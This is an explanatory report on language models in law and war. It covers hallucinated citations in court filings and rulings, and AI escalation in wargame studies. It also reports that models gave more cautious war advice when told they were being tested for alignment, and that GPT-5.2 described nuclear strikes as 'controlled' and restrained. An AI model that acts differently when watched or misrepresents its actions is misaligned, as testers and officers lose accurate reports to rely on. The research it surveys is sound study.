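| Model rates guilt higher when incriminating evidence comes last | GPT-4o | Weaker effect in GPT-5.2 |
| Model favours the stronger advocate | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and others | None known, though Gemini 3.1 Pro took part in the tests of order and one-sided argument |
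| Answers on ordinary meaning change with the wording | Commercial models available in 2025 | None known |

The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 suggests that newer models may be less sensitive to order, and perhaps to wording. There is no similar sign that they are becoming less formalist. If anything, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law more strictly than the judges did, even where the law left some discretion.

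Courts may not use the strongest models, because courts and government agencies may prefer models they can download and run on their own computers, for privacy and security, as Suttle notes. In experiments by Suttle and Lillis, those models were much easier to sway. When shown only the argument against their original conclusion, the downloadable models from DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral reversed their conclusion 72% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 19% for the leading commercial models.

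## What happened when lawyers and judges relied on them?

The first famous case was Mata v. Avianca, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury from a serving cart. In 2023 his lawyers filed a brief in a New York federal court citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its false confirmation. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake, but others went on to make it.

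### What the best-known count includes

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that by 23 November 2026 the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases involving material invented by generative AI. He includes a case if a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party relied on such material, and leaves out allegations apart from a few he judges worth including. A case is therefore counted only if someone notices the invention, the court mentions it in writing, and Charlotin finds the decision. He told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court records there are easier to get. In October, American cases made up 1,492 of the 2,184 then listed, according to the legal technology company Vaquill (2026).

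Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted by Willison (2025), found that people representing themselves accounted for most of the American cases. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had collected 100 entries by late October, and he provisionally attributes 64% to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers or their firms. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that some entries are only suspected cases and that inclusion does not establish that anyone used AI.

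The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The quarterly totals for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools. The decline is probably real, but the latest totals are likely to rise as he finds more cases. The database has grown by 1,644 cases since mid-December 2025, while the totals for 2026 add up to only 1,390. The other 250 or so presumably date from 2025 or earlier and took him a while to find.

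Charlotin does not think there are that many fabrications, "all things considered". American courts alone receive millions of new cases a year, so the known fabrications affect a tiny share of cases. But nobody knows how many filings a language model helped to write, or how many fabrications went unnoticed, so we cannot calculate an error rate from the count.

### A restraining order in Mississippi

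In June 2025, teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to block House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. The case went to Henry Wingate, a federal judge since 1985. On 20 July he issued a temporary restraining order, which pauses enforcement of a law while the court considers the case. One of his clerks had used the AI search tool Perplexity on the draft.

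The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, including the Mississippi Library Association, and two defendants whom nobody had sued in those roles. It cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record and who, the appeal court later wrote, "may not even exist". It also attributed to the law four phrases that are not in it, including "critical race theory", and stated without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled programmes. These details come from the appeal court's opinion, as described in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) and *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026).

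The clerk could have caught most of these errors in a few minutes by checking the names against the complaint and searching the text of the law for the quoted phrases. Wingate later wrote that the clerk had used Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", but that does not explain why no one corrected the names.

The next check was the standard review in Judge Wingate's chambers. Wingate said that the draft had skipped it and reached the docket, the court's official record of the case, by mistake. If so, nobody carried out the review that could have caught the errors.

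Two days after the order, when it was already in force, the state's lawyers filed a motion pointing out the errors. They could be expected to notice them, since they knew who had sued their client.

The court then made the errors harder to see. It replaced the original order on the docket with a corrected version, backdated to 20 July, without explaining the change. When the state asked it to restore the original as a superseded order, the court refused and called the mistakes "clerical". The docket should let anyone see what a court has ordered, but the court controlled what stayed on it. The appeal judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original to a later motion, because they could not have read it otherwise.

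The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk* as a decision of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, but no such case exists. The newspaper Mississippi Today publicly questioned the citation that same month, and a search of any legal database would have shown that the case was not real. Wingate's account of a draft released early by mistake cannot explain this error, because by then his chambers knew that the first version was unreliable. Perhaps the staff fixed the mistakes on the state's list and did not recheck the rest.

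Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Wingate on 6 October to ask whether AI had played a part. Wingate replied through the courts' administrative office. He named Perplexity, blamed "a lapse in human oversight" and described a new plan for reviewing drafts. He gave this explanation, which the state's motion had failed to obtain, about three months after the order. A senator cannot overturn a court's decision, and the order blocking the law stood.

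Wingate had meanwhile replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer, and the state appealed to the Fifth Circuit. At the hearing, one appeal judge asked whether the panel could be sure that invented citations had not swayed the decision, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. It is very hard to tell from a written opinion whether they had, for the same reasons that a model's own explanations are hard to trust.

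On 22 October 2026 the panel vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge, a step it described as extraordinary. It called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The panel did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it did not sanction Wingate, although lawyers who file invented material are often fined. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) reports that Mississippi can enforce the law again in the meantime. The plaintiffs therefore lost their protection partly because of material invented by the court, not by their own lawyers.

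The panel also faulted Wingate for misreading Supreme Court precedent, but could not say who was responsible. Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law to suit a policy agenda. A misreading of precedent could come from the judge, the clerk or the model, and other judges could even agree with it. It is easier to blame Perplexity for a plaintiff who never sued, since a person would have little reason to make one up. Judge Catharina Haynes, the third member of the panel, joined only the final paragraph of the opinion, which vacates the injunction and reassigns the case.

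### The same failure in other courts

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion in the same month as Wingate's order. He had refused to dismiss a securities case against the drug company CorMedix, and a defence lawyer told him in a letter that the opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of real cases. Neals later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his chambers' policy, and that the draft had gone out before the usual review. Wingate gave a very similar explanation, but he replaced his order with another version rather than openly withdrawing it as Neals did. Charlotin also lists a Colombian case from November 2025 in which the Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations.

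In Mississippi and New Jersey, the opposing lawyers read the document closely and had a reason to complain. That check is weaker when both sides rely on a model. *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'* (Amir, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a judge had removed the lawyers from a case after finding that both sides were using AI to argue it. If both sides file invented citations, each has something to lose by challenging the other's, and the judge may have to do all the checking. Some courts now expect lawyers to report fake citations in the other side's filings. *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (Robert, 2026) describes judges who admonished lawyers for failing to do so, and at least two who refused to award them fees or grant them relief.

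A person can also rely on a model without meaning to. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England, Ravinder Dhillon, had cited a nonexistent case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the passage reproduced in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Banning staff from using chatbots may not prevent this, because search engines can now show a model's answer above the results.

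The most serious of these cases involved invented testimony. Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in New Mexico, took on the appeal of Oscar Renee Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence for murder. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, apparently including statements that the shooter wore dark pants and a white shirt. The state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000 in September 2026, held him in contempt and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Aarons said he had not understood the extent to which AI could invent facts. A public defender has taken over the appeal, which is still pending.

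Invented testimony is harder to catch than an invented case. Anyone with a legal database can look up a case, but checking whether a witness testified requires the trial record. In an appeal, the court and the lawyers on each side have that record. Sandoval presumably knew who had testified at his trial, but a client in prison may not see a brief before his lawyer files it.

### Visible and invisible errors

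An invented citation is the easiest of a language model's mistakes to find, because checking whether the cited source exists requires no legal skill.

| Error | What a checker must do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cited case does not exist | Search for its name | *Cousins*, in Wingate's corrected order |
| The quotation is not in the source | Open the source and search for the words | Phrases attributed to House Bill 1193 |
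| The testimony never happened | Search the trial record | Aarons's brief |
| The case is real but does not support the argument | Read the case and understand it | *Leiske v. Kidd*, described below |
| A relevant case or fact is missing | Do the research, or read the file, again | Rarely noticed |

Charlotin's entries fit this pattern. In 39 of fifty entries that he dates between 4 and 17 November 2025, courts identified an invented case, rule or exhibit. In another nine, they found or suspected false quotations but no invented source. Courts found misrepresentations of real law in 21 of the fifty, but in 19 of these they had also found something invented. The other two involved only misrepresentation.

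There are two plausible reasons for this. A lawyer careless enough to file invented cases will probably misdescribe real ones too. Judges who find a fake case in a brief are also likely to check the rest more closely and find misreadings they would otherwise have missed. Lawyers misread cases without any help from AI, so a court that finds only a misreading has little reason to suspect a model, and its decision is unlikely to enter the database. The count is therefore a poor guide to how often lawyers adopt a model's misreading of the law. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) ranks fabricated citations first among the recorded types of error, but that ranking reflects what courts notice as well as what models get wrong.

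The fall in Charlotin's quarterly totals has the same limitation, because a search tool that retrieves real judgments will invent fewer of them but can still misstate what they decided. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools of this kind hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those products are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that attaching a model to a database did not by itself prevent hallucinations.

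In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer's correction made errors harder to find without fixing them. In January 2026 the defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief attributed invented quotations and legal propositions to real cases. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted using an AI tool without verifying the citations and filed a correction. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* recounts that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A search for the quoted words would have exposed the first version, but finding the errors in the second required reading the cases.

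Other corrections have failed because they contained further fabrications. Masnick (2026) reports in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that cited more of them. In an Indiana case on Charlotin's list, a man representing himself got the court's permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further inventions.

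### Is this just carelessness?

Many lawyers would say that these cases reveal nothing new about AI. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, makes this argument about the LeTennier case, in which the appeal papers contained 23 fake citations. The lawyer told the court that 90% of his citations were accurate, and he had cited many of the fake ones after learning of the problem. The court fined him $5,000 for the fake citations. The article concludes that the case is less about new technology than about the old duty to check every fact and citation before filing.

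Judges increasingly hold lawyers responsible for AI errors in their filings. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," one wrote in a ruling quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. Another judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs after finding fictitious material in three filings, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

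The argument is right about responsibility. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for it, whether a model or a colleague wrote the first draft. The person filing could have caught nearly every invention described here by checking it. The inventions also don't show that the underlying case was bad. Charlotin told AFP that some of these lawyers still win because they were right on the merits, and Rollo's clients did.

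Carelessness is a less convincing explanation of why the errors happen. If Charlotin is right that the number of cases is falling mainly because the tools have improved, then the tools were part of the cause. He calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue". Until language models arrived, a citation with a plausible name, volume and page number was decent evidence that somebody had seen the case, and busy readers could reasonably rely on that.

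Rollo also had reason to know better. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of Perplexity's business product. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Rollo gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. All three had a chance to catch the errors, and each may have assumed that another would. The judge ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but not to take an ethics course, because he had already taken several and led training on the subject.

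Telling people to be diligent helps even less when they have no lawyer. Someone contesting a dismissal on their own may lack access to a legal database and may not know that a real case can be cited for something the court never decided.

Checking a model's work can also take up the time it was meant to save. To check ChatGPT's summary, Aarons would have had to read the trial transcript, which was the work he was trying to avoid. He plainly should have read it for a murder appeal, but lawyers may be less likely to check so thoroughly in a small claim that earns them a few hundred dollars.

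The recorded cases look like failures of diligence partly because those are the failures courts can recognise. A lawyer can check every citation and quotation, as most of these judges asked, and still adopt a model's plausible misreading of a real case. The court may then adopt it too, unless the other side notices.

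## How do language models behave when asked for military advice?

In simulated crises, language models often threaten to use nuclear weapons, but how often they use them depends heavily on the game's rules. In one set of games from 2026, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games. In a much larger test that offered no reward for winning, they chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers. A model's advice can also change when the user asks again, switches language or adds a single sentence. In tests on the law of war, the leading commercial models of early 2026 respected legal limits 85% to 92% of the time, while models small enough to run on a laptop usually broke them.

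### How a simulated crisis works

A researcher tells each model which state or leader it represents, describes the crisis and supplies a list of actions, which may run from concessions to nuclear war. The models choose their actions, and software calculates the results and shows them to the models before the next turn. Each action has a score for how much it escalates the conflict, so the researcher can compare how far and how fast different models escalate.

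In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the opposing leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models chose from 30 actions, each with a numerical score. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities 1,000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores.

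On each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then announces an intention, which need not be true, and chooses an action without seeing the opponent's choice. The side that escalates further gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' escalation scores. For example, if one state launches a full conventional assault (80) and the other a tactical nuclear strike (450), the second state gains territory. Both sides also lose forces, and any action at the nuclear level carries a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that makes it more severe than the model intended. A state wins by getting far enough ahead on territory or by leading when time runs out.

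### Three early studies

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models act as invented nations. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the study tested five models in a 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and in no predictable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base performed worst, but it is a version of GPT-4 without post-training, so it is a poor guide to the products that armed forces buy.

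Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the scenario.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) let five models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Each model's answers to the same crisis differed by much more than wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. Such differences are not always errors, since two different recommendations can both be sound.

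### Nuclear strikes in 20 games out of 21

Payne used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against itself. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats against major cities. The table gives each model's record over 14 appearances, counting the game against itself as two.

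| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of threats against cities | Full nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, by accident |

In both of GPT-5.2's nuclear wars, the model chose a lower level of nuclear action and the accident rule raised it, although some of the paper's footnotes describe the higher levels as deliberate choices. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

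Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight games. Some of the deadline scenarios were also more alarming, including one with a warning of an imminent nuclear attack and the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. But the deadline probably did matter, because GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a race for mining rights, where neither state's survival was at stake.

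GPT-5.2's explanations could sound moderate even when its actions were not. It justified one set of nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An officer reading that explanation under pressure might mistake the strikes for a restrained response.

The rules help explain why the models escalated so much. Civilian deaths did not affect who won, and a model that offered concessions lost territory to an opponent that offered none, which moved it closer to defeat. Threats against cities gained less territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so both sides had a reason to use one. The models had no access to the scores, but they could track the changes in territory.

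### Many threats, few launches

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the details and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

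These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because a single game contains about 31 choices. If models used nuclear weapons in 2% of choices, and each choice were independent, the share of games with at least one use would be

$$1 - 0.98^{31} \approx 0.47$$

The number of choices therefore explains only part of the gap between 2% and 95%. The contest probably explains much of the rest, because the models in the larger test had no opponent to beat and no territory to win. GPT-5.2 was the only model in both studies, so differences between the other models may also explain some of the gap.

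The models' advice varied greatly with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in states' nuclear policies, which the models sometimes took into account, rather than bias. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

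The models often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and this share ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Users can often choose a less random setting than this test used, which would make the answers more repeatable but not necessarily better. Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

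### What a sentence or a language can change

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game in which a nuclear launch always wins. The model advises a nuclear power whose opponent cannot retaliate, and chooses only the last of ten moves. The prompt never mentions civilians. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in both languages, while Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in either.

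Touchent attributes the difference to the language the model reasons in. Given an English prompt, Sonnet launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese. But with neither instruction it launched 40% of the time, so much of the gap comes from the instruction to reason in English. That instruction more than doubled the launch rate, though few officers would expect it to affect the advice.

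Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, used newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. He asked 20 models to rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to start a war, and varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", every model became less willing and the average fell to 7.3.

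The sentence also changed which factor mattered most. The chance of success had been the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models, but adding the sentence made civilian deaths the most important for 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. There was no clear sign that they gave more weight to civilian deaths in general.

This result should worry anyone who tests a model before buying it, because a model that detects a safety test may give the testers more cautious advice than it later gives an officer. However, Chupilkin's sentence was unusually blunt, and he does not claim that the models were being deceptive.

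### Do the models respect the law of war?

The law of war limits what a commander may attack and how. The D.C. Bar's *Is All Fair in War?* explains that the principle of distinction confines attacks to military personnel, equipment and facilities. Proportionality requires the attacker to weigh the military advantage against the civilian harm they expect but do not intend. Even if an attack passes both tests, the attacker must take precautions to spare civilians.

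In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models violated the legal principle of distinction by attacking civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a crisis went on, from 16.5 on Drinkall's casualty measure in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

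The three models acted as combatants in a game, chose from a fixed set of actions, and have since been replaced by newer versions. Those rates, as high as two-thirds, therefore do not predict how often a model's recommendations to a real headquarters would be unlawful. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept, but it shows that the choice of model can greatly change the risk to civilians.

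Models do better when a request is openly unlawful. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models such requests, and most refused. But a staff officer is more likely to ask for a plan to take a town than to make an openly unlawful request, and the model must then identify protected sites, such as a hospital, without being prompted.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The models drafted plans for situations involving human shields, heritage sites and other legal problems. Three models then marked the plans against checklists written by experts in military law.

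| Model | Respected the legal limits | Refused to answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The three markers, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, graded their own plans as well as those of other models. The checklists limit favouritism, and the gap between the large and small models is too wide for favouritism to explain.

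Small models matter because a unit without a reliable connection may have to run one on its own equipment. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to make it faster, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%. The small models sometimes approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. The leading models made subtler mistakes, such as misjudging proportionality when an attack had several aims.

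Refusals were a poor indicator of legal judgement. All the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused the similarly violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union.

Models broke the law mostly when they failed to identify that a rule applied. Li and colleagues found that switching on the models' reasoning modes raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points. They suggest that users tell a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. This would take almost no effort, but they did not test it.

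Conflicting intelligence harmed the models' decisions more than missing intelligence did. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its military decisions when it had full information. Its score fell to 0.74 when the researchers removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced the same share with contradictory reports. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the rest, which is dangerous in war because an enemy may plant false reports.

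### Why no single number settles proportionality

Suppose an enemy headquarters occupies the basement of an apartment building, and a model estimates that bombing it would kill 12 civilians. The question is whether that harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

The number 12 could describe very different situations. Perhaps 12 people live in the building and rarely leave. Or there may be an 80% chance that it is almost empty and three people would die, and a 20% chance that families are sheltering there and 48 would die. The average is the same:

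$$0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 48 = 12$$

In the second situation, watching the entrance for a few hours might show which is true, and the duty to take precautions gives the commander a strong reason to wait if possible.

The military advantage is uncertain too. Destroying the headquarters would help a great deal if its staff are directing an attack on a nearby town, but very little if they left yesterday. A model could estimate the chance that they are still there, but somebody must still decide how much removing them from the battle would matter.

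A tool might combine military advantage and expected deaths into one score. Suppose a strike is expected to kill 12 people, and the tool gives its military advantage 20 points. If each death counts as one point, the harm comes to 12 and the strike passes. If each death counts as two points, the harm comes to 24 and the same strike fails. The law doesn't specify how to weigh lives against military advantage, so whoever sets the weights largely decides the case, possibly years before the strike is proposed.

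Even a good answer about this strike would leave out the alternatives. A smaller bomb might kill four people but have only a 50% chance of destroying the headquarters. The D.C. Bar article gives the example of a weapons cache on a school playground, which an attacker could strike at night when no children are there. Whatever the score, the commander should wait if a delay would save most of the 12 people with little loss of military advantage.

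*Poli-Bias* (2026) includes a scenario in which an air force drops a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant. The bomb kills 106 civilians, and experts say that safer methods were available. A model condemned the attack both when Saudi Arabia was the attacker and when Yemen was, which suggests that it treated the two countries fairly in this case. But its task was much easier than a commander's, because the scenario included the death toll and the alternatives, while a commander has to judge the attack on what is known beforehand.

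### Could a model help a military lawyer?

A more modest use would be to help the lawyer who advises the commander. A model could look for protected sites in a plan, find relevant treaty provisions or list the facts still missing from a casualty estimate. There is little published evidence on how well this works, but Li and colleagues ran a small, relevant test in which five models judged whether 27 proposed plans were lawful. The models agreed with human experts 71.1% of the time when they judged freely and 88.9% when they followed the experts' checklists.

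The percentages imply that 13 of the plans were lawful and 14 were not. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate model when judging freely, but it judged four of the unlawful plans lawful and two of the lawful plans unlawful. With the checklist, it judged two unlawful plans lawful and made no errors on the lawful ones. The experts did much of the difficult legal work when they wrote the checklist, so the result supports using a model to apply a lawyer's questions but not to replace the lawyer.

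This fits the advice of Probasco and colleagues, who would limit language models to a defined set of tested tasks. They warn against products marketed as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because users will use them for tasks that nobody has tested. For example, a military lawyer who has found a model good at searching treaties might next ask it whether 12 deaths are too many.

### Are these games a fair test?

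Payne acknowledges that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of them. This is a good reason not to expect a chatbot to order a launch, but it is less reassuring about the use of models by staff who prepare options for commanders. If an officer asks a model for three options, the commander may never see a fourth. Jensen and colleagues also worry that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could help make such threats seem normal. It is less clear whether officers would follow the suggestions, since some experiments have found that soldiers distrust machines.

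Choosing from a fixed list of actions is also unlike giving real advice. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with a "None of the above" option, models took it in 12 of 64 crisis answers and 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear questions. In these answers they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions, for instance proposing diplomacy backed by pressure. Twelve of the 40 proposals departed from what the model usually chose, eight towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. Multiple choice therefore makes the models' advice look cruder than it is, and perhaps slightly more aggressive.

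Military systems may behave differently from the public models in these tests because they have their own instructions, documents and tools. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that armed forces deploy such systems without transparent testing, so outsiders can't easily check for differences.

There is only weak evidence for the claim, made by some people, that models are more cautious than humans. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models made similar choices to people at first but later diverged, and they stressed stability and cooperation when explaining their choices. Models can use cooperative language without acting cautiously, as GPT-5.2's "controlled" nuclear strikes show. The low ratings in Chupilkin's experiment suggest that models are often reluctant to start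 a war, but he did not ask any people the same questions. Payne had no human players either, so we don't know whether human leaders would have stopped short of nuclear weapons if they had been rewarded with territory for out-escalating an opponent.

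## What do recent wars show about reliance on AI in targeting?

In several recent wars, people attacked civilians after software identified a target, but no public evidence shows that a language model selected a wrong target. The best-documented case is the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The mistake began with an outdated database entry, and officials disagree about whether reliance on AI kept people from catching it. The evidence from Gaza and Somalia mainly concerns scoring systems and image recognition.

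### From raw data to an approved strike

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, changed targeting in two main ways, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars. It trained algorithms to detect people and vehicles in images and video, and it brought data from many sources onto one screen. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir replaced it.

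Targeting a moving object, such as a missile launcher, starts with sensor data. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that in Iran Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a "common operating picture". Image-recognition software marks objects in the images, such as a truck that may carry missiles. Maven then identifies the unit best placed to strike and generates courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. A commander decides whether to strike.

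A fixed target, such as a naval base, goes through a different process because analysts identified it long ago and recorded its location and function in a database. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, maintains a target list that was compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinize. Reviewers look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike. They can have image-recognition software compare satellite pictures pixel by pixel, but this check depends on a reviewer first noticing something odd.

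Accounts differ on whether the language model informs targeting decisions or recommends them. Albergotti writes that Anthropic's Claude quickly scans and summarises documents for Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. US forces also struck about 1,000 targets that day, so some reports may have attributed the whole platform's output to Claude.

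| Task | What does the work | Example of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a launcher in drone video | Image recognition | It labels a bus as a launcher |
| Establishing what a building is | A database entry written by analysts | Nobody records that the building has changed use |
| Condensing reports about a site | Language model | The summary omits the one report that contradicts the rest |
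| Matching a target to a unit and weapon | Planning tools in Maven | They propose a larger bomb than the target requires |
| Approving the strike | Commander, with legal advice | The commander accepts an earlier error |

Maven's image recognition had a poor record a few years ago. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The current software may be much better. These rates are of little help in assessing cases where a database has already labelled a building as a military base.

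### A thousand targets in a day

The United States hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and carried out about 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or 342 a day on average. The US military said on 11 March that AI could cut some processes to seconds, but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (statement reproduced in Newswav, *Old intelligence and AI?*). Critics at a hearing in Washington in September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

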